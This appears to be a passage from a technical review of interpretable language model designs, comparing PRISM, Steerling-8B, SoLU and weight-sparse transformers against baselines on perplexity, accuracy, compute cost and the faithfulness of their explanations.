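The residual in PRISM is a side path, like the one in CLMN, but it restores exactly what the prototypes leave out. The prototype layer therefore does not restrict what the model can compute, and deleting the layer from a finished model would not change its predictions.

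Apart from chance differences between runs, any loss must therefore come from training. An ordinary language model learns by minimising the cross-entropy of its next-token predictions. PRISM minimises

*L* = cross-entropy + *L*(R1) + *L*(R2) + *L*(residual)

with a weight on each added term. The R1 term pulls every prototype towards some position in the training text, and R2 pulls every position towards some prototype. The last term penalises the squared length of the residual. Because *ẑ* cancels out of the prediction, the cross-entropy does not train the prototypes at all. They learn from the other three terms, which also push the backbone to produce vectors that cluster neatly, whether or not this helps it to predict.

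The PRISM researchers varied the strength of R1 and R2 in 124-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories. In the table, coverage is the average similarity between a prototype and the closest text position, with a maximum of 1. The perplexities are calculated from the published cross-entropies.

| Clustering (R1 and R2) | Perplexity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.47 | 0.179 |
| Mild | 3.47 | 0.942 |
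| Standard | 3.49 | 0.987 |
| Strong | 3.57 | 0.997 |

On these simple stories, the prototypes resemble hardly any real text without clustering. Mild clustering fixes most of this with almost no increase in perplexity, and strong clustering raises perplexity by only 3%.

Predicting from the prototypes alone hurts performance much more. With 16 active prototypes, removing the residual raised perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6. Perplexity without the residual was 9.1 with 8 active prototypes and 4.2 with 64, so shorter explanations leave more of the prediction to the residual. These models were not trained to work without a residual, and one that was might do better. Still, the increase from 3.5 to 6.6 is a better indication of how much performance is lost with a fully readable output layer than any comparison that keeps the residual.

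*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that does narrow the channel. In each layer, 32 prototypes replace the attention mechanism, and information from earlier words can reach later ones only through the channels these prototypes define. The prototypes capture nameable ideas, such as "woman", but do not stand for training examples. The largest model had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a matched Transformer in the style of Meta's LLaMA. In smaller models, the disadvantage grew from 15% for texts of 256 tokens to 34% for texts of 2,048, as one would expect if too much information had to fit through too few channels.

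### Five comparisons at 10 billion tokens

In July 2026 the PRISM researchers published comparisons with GPT-style baselines that had the same backbone, optimiser and number of training tokens. They used two text collections, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages, to which they added code and scientific text). They measured accuracy as the average over seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and reading, without training the models on the tests.

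| Training data and size | Baseline perplexity | PRISM perplexity | Increase | Baseline accuracy | PRISM accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 9.8% | 44.23 | 42.91 | −1.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 13.4% | 46.20 | 44.88 | −1.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 13.6% | 47.35 | 45.22 | −2.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 4.7% | 48.89 | 48.95 | +0.06 |
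| Nemotron-CC, 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 15.5% | 49.67 | 47.32 | −2.35 |

PRISM's perplexity is worse in every pair, including the one in which its average accuracy is slightly higher.

That pair also had different settings. The three smaller FineWeb models have 8,192 prototypes and use up to 256 of them for each token. The 1.6B model comes from a later run with 16,384 prototypes, at most 32 active, and half the weight on the clustering terms. An earlier 1.6B run, which Ley and Adebayo reported in December 2025, had a perplexity of about 17.1 and trailed the baseline by 1.1 points on a slightly different set of tests. The baseline's perplexity is the same in both reports, so apparently only PRISM was run again. This table therefore doesn't show that the loss vanishes as models grow, especially since the Nemotron model is just as large and lost the most.

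Ley and Adebayo summarised their earlier results by saying that PRISM stays within 5% of the baseline on validation loss. This is correct, but the loss is cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential. At a cross-entropy of 3, a 5% increase is 0.15, which raises perplexity by 16%.

### Why average accuracy hides the loss

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer first. Suppose a model gives the right ending of a story a probability of 40% and the best wrong ending 30%. If training with prototypes lowers the 40% to 35%, the right ending still ranks first and accuracy does not change. Perplexity is calculated over millions of tokens, and every such drop in probability raises it.

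Models this small are also close to guessing on some of the tests. Random answers would average about 36% over the seven tests, so the baselines beat chance by only 9 to 14 points. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, every model trained on 10 billion tokens scored between 49% and 53%. On BoolQ, always answering "yes" gets about 62%, and no model in the table did better.

Scores on such tests can be very noisy. The 760M PRISM scored 9 points below its baseline on BoolQ, which accounts for more than half of its average deficit, and 3.2 points above it on OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions. HellaSwag is a steadier measure because it is the largest of the seven tests, with about 10,000 questions. PRISM scored below its baseline there in all five pairs, by 0.8 to 4.8 points.

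Going from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters raised the FineWeb baseline's average accuracy by only 4.7 points, so a loss of 1.3 or 2.1 points equals a large part of that gain. The 760M PRISM did worse than the 350M baseline despite having more than twice as many parameters, with a perplexity of 18.38 against 17.83 and an average accuracy of 45.22% against 46.20%.

### Compute-equivalent cost

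A more informative measure is the compute-equivalent cost, which is how much more training an interpretable model needs to reach its baseline's score. For models of nearly the same size,

cost = (tokens the interpretable model needs / tokens the baseline used) × (baseline speed / interpretable model's speed)

The researchers trained PRISM for longer on Nemotron, which makes it possible to estimate the first ratio.

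| Model, 1.6B | Training tokens | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 billion | 15.50 | 49.67 |
| PRISM | 10 billion | 17.90 | 47.32 |
| PRISM | 20 billion | 17.19 | 46.74 |
| PRISM | 30 billion | 16.62 | 49.09 |
| PRISM | 40 billion | 15.59 | 49.11 |
| PRISM | 50 billion | 15.26 | 49.75 |

PRISM first passed the baseline on both measures at 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the baseline used. Linear interpolation between the last two rows suggests that it matched the baseline's perplexity at about 43 billion. Most of the extra compute comes from the extra tokens, because the prototype layer adds only 1.7% to the parameters and PRISM trains at 97.3% of the baseline's speed. PRISM therefore needed about 4.4 times the baseline's compute to match its perplexity, and about 5.1 times to reach the first point where it passed on both measures.

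Accuracy rises slowly with training, so a gap as small as −2.35 points takes a great deal of extra training to close. Between 10 and 20 billion tokens, average accuracy even fell while perplexity improved, because the BoolQ score dropped by 6 points.

On FineWeb, PRISM needed much less extra training to match the baseline. Its perplexity fell from 15.96 at 10 billion tokens to 14.78 after a second pass through the same data, and it would have crossed the baseline's 15.24 at roughly 15 or 16 billion. Estimates of the training tokens needed to match the baseline range from about 1.5 to 5 times the baseline's own, depending on the data and settings.

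Both estimates are rough because each uses a single baseline and a few PRISM scores. They may also be too high if the intermediate scores come from the middle of longer runs. The learning rate falls towards the end of training, which usually improves a model, so a run planned to stop at 30 billion tokens might have done better than a longer run did at that point. Fitting a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to compute, would make the estimates more reliable.

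### Tracing outputs to training data

PRISM needs this extra training, but it connects each prediction to its training data. One pass through the data finds the passages that activate each prototype most strongly. When the model predicts a token, a user can look up the active prototypes, their contributions and their associated passages. More than half of the 16,384 prototypes in the 2025 model captured word endings and grammar, and about 7% captured medical and biological language.

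Similarity to a training passage doesn't show that the model learned from it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example pushed the model towards a given output, but they are slow on large networks. PRISM restricts the calculation to the prototypes and stores the training-data part in advance. On a 124M-parameter TinyStories model, this answered a query 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a standard approximation for whole networks. Without the stored records, PRISM was only twice as fast. A stored version that ignored interactions between prototypes kept about 80% of the examples that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. Nobody has yet removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model to see whether its output changes as predicted.

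Users can also adjust the prototypes. To reduce sexual content, the researchers suppressed 86 prototypes whose favoured tokens matched a list of keywords. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, another language model's average rating of sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its rating of writing quality stayed at 1.0. The keyword list was crude, and some of the suppressed prototypes concerned gender in general.

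In another experiment, the researchers froze the 1.6B FineWeb model and trained a small set of corrections to its active prototypes. Average accuracy on four tests rose 2.7 points to 43.3%, compared with 40.4% for the ordinary GPT. The comparison is not matched, because the corrections were trained on each test's training questions and the GPT was not. The researchers also left the two-option tests out of the average after finding no consistent gains on them.

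Adding prototypes to a finished model would avoid training a new one. The researchers fitted prototypes and a new output layer to an ordinary GPT already trained on TinyStories. Its predictions stayed about as good as before, but coverage reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 for a model trained with prototypes from the start.

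## Steerling-8B: a concept layer at eight billion parameters

Guide Labs, the company behind PRISM, has also trained Steerling-8B, a much larger language model that uses concepts instead of prototypes. It has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the model and compare smaller models with and without the same concept layer. They conclude that the layer carries a small penalty that stays the same as models grow.

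### Known and unknown concepts

A general language model needs far more concepts than a restaurant-review classifier. To find them, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages with words and phrases such as "missing dog". They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. They then added about 130 labels, mostly for tone, for a total of 33,732 known concepts. A smaller network then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

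The concept names are fairly good. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of each concept's passages and rated how well different names fit those words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages fit less well. Another language model rated how present the labeled concepts were in the passages, and the average was 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means "moderately present".

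Each label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. During training, the model therefore combines the concept's activations *k*(*t*) at the individual tokens into one probability for the passage:

*P* = 1 − Π (1 − *k*(*t*))

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Training penalises differences between this probability and the label.

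The model also has 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many, which have no labels. They learn to reproduce whatever part of the Transformer's final vector *h* the known concepts leave out. A residual *ε* holds anything that both sets miss:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

Here *k̂* is the sum of the known concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by its activation, and *û* is the same sum for the unknown concepts. The output layer is linear, so the score (logit) of each possible token *y* splits into the same three parts:

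score(*y*) = *k̂* · *W*(*y*) + *û* · *W*(*y*) + *ε* · *W*(*y*)

The table shows invented numbers for the token "olive". The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token.

| Part | Activation | Effect on "olive" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Mediterranean cuisine | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known: restaurant reviews | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unknown concept no. 5,012 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
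| Residual | | | 0.7 |
| Score | | | 5.0 |

As in PRISM, the residual restores exactly what the other parts miss, so any loss of performance must come from training. Steerling-8B's training rewards the network for recognising concepts and randomly deletes some of the residual to discourage reliance on it.

### How a scaling law compares two designs

A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as its builders spend more computation on training. A scaling law describes this with a formula such as

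*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^*α*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations and *L* is the lowest loss that this much compute can buy. With an exponent *α* of −0.060, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.060), or 0.96.

Madsen and colleagues estimated the lowest loss for each of four compute budgets. For each budget, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that all used about the same compute. They fitted a curve through each budget's losses and took the curve's lowest point, then fitted the scaling law to the four lowest points. They also fitted a second formula, which includes a loss that no amount of compute would remove.

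They did this for four families of models, two autoregressive and two diffusion. The autoregressive models predict the next token, as GPT-2 does. The diffusion models, like Steerling, learn to fill in hidden tokens and write text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each kind has one family with the concept layer and one without, trained on the same data with the same optimiser and learning rate.

| Family | Compute budgets (operations) | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Final loss (90% interval) |
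|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

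Diffusion models' losses are estimates of an upper bound, and different estimation methods give results up to one unit apart. The two diffusion models' losses can be compared with each other but not with the autoregressive models' losses.

### Is the offset small and fixed?

As compute increases, the loss in both pairs falls faster with the concept layer than without it, and the intervals for the exponents do not overlap, which is inconsistent with a fixed offset. If the fitted laws held exactly, a thirtyfold increase in compute would lower the ratio of the concept model's loss to its baseline's by 3% for autoregressive models and 6% for diffusion models.

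Madsen and colleagues attribute how steeply the concept models seem to improve with size to the smallest models, for which a list of 33,732 concepts is far too large, rather than to a benefit of concepts. In the smallest configuration, the concept layer holds 89% of the parameters and, by their formula, performs about two thirds of the computation. In Steerling, it accounts for about 4% of the parameters and 3% of the computation. The small concept models are therefore at a disadvantage that shrinks as the backbone grows, which makes their improvement look unusually steep.

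This is reasonable evidence that the penalty does not grow over the tested range, but it does not show how large the penalty is once the handicap has faded. The obvious check is to compare losses at the two compute budgets the families share, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. But Madsen and colleagues only plot these losses, and they do not quantify the offset they call small.

An earlier report, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, has the same limitation of giving its results as curves. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained three sizes of each kind of model, with and without concepts, on the same data. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests "almost" overlapped throughout training, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax". However, PRISM's results show that average accuracy on such tests can hide clearly worse perplexity.

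The estimates of final loss are too uncertain to be conclusive. Their intervals overlap in both pairs, and the one for diffusion models with concepts is more than two units wide. The central estimates imply that unlimited compute would lower an autoregressive model's perplexity to 6.4 without concepts and 3.3 with them, but it is hard to see how a concept layer could nearly halve a model's lowest possible perplexity.

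The concept layer also seems to change the best model size for a given compute budget. With 100 times more compute, the best size becomes about 11 times larger for ordinary autoregressive models and about 17 times larger for those with concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe this change as small. For diffusion models, the direction of the change is unclear. The exponent relating best size to compute is 0.632 without concepts, but with them it is 0.686 in the paper's text and 0.503 in one of its tables.

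The claim also covers a wider range of compute than the paired comparisons do. Madsen and colleagues write of "three orders of magnitude of compute", but the budgets in those comparisons span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for those with concepts. Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 760 times the largest budget for an ordinary model. The gap between the two kinds of model stays small up to 10²⁰ operations and may well stay small beyond that, but these experiments do not test larger budgets.

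Madsen and colleagues tested whether they could predict Steerling's loss from the small concept models. The better of two formulas predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. They count this as a success, and it may be one for planning a training run, but the test is too coarse to detect a loss of performance. The difference of 0.11 corresponds to about 12% in perplexity, which is within the range of PRISM's shortfalls against its baselines. The prediction also comes from other models with concepts, so it cannot show how an ordinary model would have done.

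### Steerling against six open models

Madsen and colleagues compared the finished base model with six open models of similar size on seven tests, including common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
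| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling has a higher average score than two of the six comparison models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of GSM8K. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% after the main training run to 44.4% after mid-training, a shorter stage of 150 billion tokens with much more mathematics and code. Its lead over the two models therefore probably reflects the choice of training data. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, behind DeepSeek's 37.4%.

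The four stronger models used more training compute than Steerling. Madsen and colleagues say that all six models used 2 to 16 times as much, while Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives an upper figure of 10. The lower figure looks too high for Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took only slightly more compute than training Steerling.

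The comparison does not include an ordinary 8B model trained on the same data as Steerling, so the table does not measure an accuracy gap between matched models. The six other models differ from Steerling in data, training and compute, and five of them are autoregressive. The sixth, LLaDA, is a diffusion model like Steerling. It scored almost the same as Steerling on HellaSwag (70.5% against 70.3%) but far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (65.9% against 46.4%).

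Some of Steerling's deficit may come from its training schedule rather than its concept layer. During the main run, the researchers gradually hid more of each text, until the model had little context to learn from. Its MMLU score fell about a quarter from its peak, which they blame on this schedule. An ordinary diffusion model trained the same way might have declined just as much, in which case comparing Steerling with other models makes the concept layer look worse than it is. But that model might also have beaten Steerling easily.

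Training a twin of Steerling without the concept layer would be expensive, since the main run kept 320 A100 graphics processors busy for about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. Publishing the losses and test scores of the smaller pairs would take almost no work, and readers would learn more about the effect of the concept layer from them than from a comparison with Llama 2.

### Training without the residual

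Before the main run, Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of removing the residual. They trained two versions of a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, one of which had to compute every score from known and unknown concepts alone.

The version without the residual had a higher loss from the start and never caught up. Its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost almost half of its lead over chance without the residual. Madsen and colleagues call this "a large, persistent capability penalty" and kept the residual in Steerling, partly because they did not know how the penalty would change with scale.

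This experiment is the closest the paper comes to measuring how much a strict bottleneck hurts performance, and it probably underestimates the effect. The model without a residual could still carry information through about 100,000 unnamed concepts. A model limited to the 33,732 named ones would presumably do worse.

Guide Labs, by contrast, had announced that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several tests. Both results can be right. Steerling was trained with parts of its residual randomly missing, so it may have learned to use its concepts to make up for some of the loss. The 2025 result from Ismail and colleagues is harder to explain, because their design had no residual at all and still stayed close to its baselines.

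### What the 0.876 measures

Madsen and colleagues measure Steerling's use of its concepts with a score called concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. In the "olive" example, the known concepts contribute 2.3, the unknown concepts 2.0 and the residual 0.7, so the concept contribution is 4.3/5.0, or 0.86. Steerling's average over many predictions was 0.876 after mid-training.

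The score counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contributed only 0.1 to "olive" and the unnamed ones 4.2, the score would still be 86%, although a reader could name the source of only 2% of the total. The paper's tables give no separate figure for the named concepts.

The unknown concepts are in effect a second residual, since they are trained to reproduce everything the known concepts leave out. If they did so perfectly, the concept contribution would be 100% no matter how little the known concepts contributed. A preliminary experiment suggests that the unknown concepts account for much of the total. When the researchers compressed the unknown concepts' vectors to save memory, the concept contribution fell from about 90% to 80%.

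Taking absolute values causes another problem, because large contributions can cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is then 10/11, or 91%, yet the final score equals the residual's contribution.

These weaknesses also affect the claim that interpretability improves with scale. Concept contribution rose with compute in the small models, but better unknown concepts could account for the entire rise. Another of the four measures tests the known concepts more directly. A language model rated how well the tokens that each known concept favours match its name, and Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. This is good evidence that many known concepts have sensible effects on the output, but it doesn't show how large those effects are.

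### Do the named concepts drive the output?

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The sum partly answers this, because every active concept adds a known amount to each token's score. But the objection still has some merit because of the residual. If the concept layer failed to detect that a passage was about cooking, the residual would grow by exactly the missing amount and the prediction would stay the same.

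Steering provides some evidence about whether a concept's vector affects what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues added one concept's learned vector to the hidden state in several of the Transformer's layers and let the model continue a fixed prompt. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality. The table gives averages over 72 random concepts, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low.

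| Stage | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run | No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main run | Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering usually brought the concept into the text but somewhat reduced the text's quality. For roughly a third of the concepts, however, the activation stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added the concept's vector. The concept contribution was already 0.851 at that stage, and the named concepts' favoured tokens matched their names almost as well as in the final model. Good scores on these two measures therefore did not guarantee that a user could control the model through its concepts.

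Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of added concept vectors in the model's training. Such a failure is possible because the layer uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another to write it back into the hidden state.

During mid-training, the researchers added this practice in four short phases, injecting concept vectors and rewarding the model for activating the right concept and for favouring words typical of it. To isolate the effect, they ran 10 billion tokens of mid-training with and without these phases. The phases raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24 but raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14, and scores on five ordinary tests hardly changed. Most of the improvement in the concept score since the main run therefore came from ordinary further training. The final model's harmonic mean was 1.15, about what the earlier model achieved when the researchers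 simply described the concept in the prompt.

These results rule out the extreme objection that the concept vectors have no effect on the text. They are weaker evidence about ordinary predictions, when nobody is steering. The added vector enters the Transformer before the concept layer, so it can also change the unknown concepts and the residual. The known concepts also owe some of their influence to the researchers training the model to respond to injections. A more direct test would replace the known concepts' contribution with its average, as Debot and Marra did with side paths, and count how many predictions change.

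## Transformers with sparse weights and activations

Steerling and PRISM have readable output layers, but the Transformer underneath is still a black box. Other researchers have tried to make the Transformer itself readable, either by changing how its neurons work or by removing most of the connections between them.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

A neuron combines its inputs into one number, its activation. Ideally each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) favours an explanation called superposition. On this view, a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, which does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

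The overlap also affects the weights. A Transformer's layers communicate through one shared vector, the residual stream, which has fewer numbers than the model has concepts. Weights that connect one pair of concepts can therefore connect other pairs by accident. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these accidental connections a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, not just its output on a single text.

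Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a one-layer Transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its weight matrices together to get the direct effect of each token, position and learned feature on the rest of the model, including the score of every possible next token. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

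In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token is "IN", and its largest virtual weight raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model cancel this effect, so the model still predicts "E". But anyone who tried to understand the model by reading its largest weights would be misled.

The researchers then removed the virtual weights that least affected the output. The table shows the results on text the model had not seen, with perplexity increases calculated from the published losses.

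| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 7.3% | 50 million |

Most of the weights can be removed with little harm to the predictions, but removing them did not improve the predictions at any of these levels. Deleting only harmful weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", might help slightly. But measuring the harm done by every weight takes too much compute even in this tiny model, and nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. A one-layer model would still leave a reader with tens of millions of weights to examine. When Turner and colleagues cut the number of weights to about the number of original parameters, the predictions became much worse.

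### SoLU: one concept per neuron

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition during training. They replaced the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, with a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share leaves a concept concentrated in one neuron almost unchanged, since (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks a concept spread over four neurons from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the model to learn a separate neuron for each important concept during training.

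This change alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. The comparison is unusually large in scale, and it is well matched because both kinds of model had the same training settings, which the researchers had not tuned for SoLU.

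To test readability, Elhage and colleagues looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. They tested 60 neurons per model, so this smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

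The extra LayerNorm also weakens the result because it undoes the shrinking. It turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so a concept that SoLU has suppressed can return at full strength. The researchers judged the activations before this step, where such a concept is barely visible. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after LayerNorm, many more of its weak activations came from unrelated text.

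Elhage and colleagues warned that these hidden features could give a false sense of understanding. They also later became more pessimistic about their readability test because it considered only strong activations. Because the LayerNorm works much like a side path, SoLU's equal performance doesn't show that a Transformer can become fully readable without losing performance.

The loss without LayerNorm also does not isolate how much readability reduces performance. The researchers had added LayerNorm because they thought it would make training easier, and easier training may account for part of the recovery.

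### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of zeros grew gradually, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

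Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few positions in the residual stream. The part that stayed dense is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. People can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs.

The researchers measured readability by finding the smallest part of the model that could do a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they isolated a circuit as follows:

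1. They divided the model into nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream.
2. They trained a mask to switch off as many nodes as possible. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current text.
3. They stopped at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
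4. They counted the edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer contains one neuron that is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

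When sparse and ordinary models had equal loss on the training distribution, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges. Part of this difference comes from using edges as the measure. Ten neurons and ten input channels have 100 edges between them in an ordinary network, where almost no weight is zero, but may have only a handful in a sparse one. Still, anyone trying to understand the ordinary circuit would have to account for all 100.

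Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If each open bracket counts as 1, two among 20 tokens average 0.10, but two among 100 tokens average only 0.02. The researchers expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

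These examples are among the easiest. Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

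### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions, because those weights could go in more possible positions. A larger sparse model can therefore match the loss of a smaller ordinary one, which allowed the researchers to compare circuits between the two.

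But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For PRISM, the compute-equivalent factor was roughly 1.5 to 5.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. An H100 graphics processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose units that can skip scattered zeros. Better software could reduce the waste, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The researchers have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

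They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate activations between the models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type. If this works more widely, people could keep the accurate model and read its sparse counterpart, though they would have to check that the two compute the answer in the same way. So far the evidence comes from two tasks on four-layer models.

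### Small circuits and faithful circuits

A small circuit is useful only if the full model relies on it. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the model does rely on these circuits. They also tested the circuits by freezing all other nodes at their average values, but this test is fairly lenient. A stricter test would give those nodes the values they take on other texts, and early results suggested that the circuits would have more trouble passing it. The researchers also rescaled the model's output after pruning, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified.

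A 2026 replication by Drori strengthens the concern. Turner and colleagues report that Drori found the circuits can be small and interpretable yet unfaithful to the model's computation, and that Drori cautioned against judging such models only by their loss and circuit size.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It tested a coding model from Gao and colleagues, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparsity makes weights interpretable, but one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

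### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Researchers at the company Goodfire argue that ordinary networks may not need a redesign. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) attributes the apparent messiness of early image networks to flawed architectures and weak tools rather than superposition. In the last layer of one such network, standard architectural improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in size or training data.

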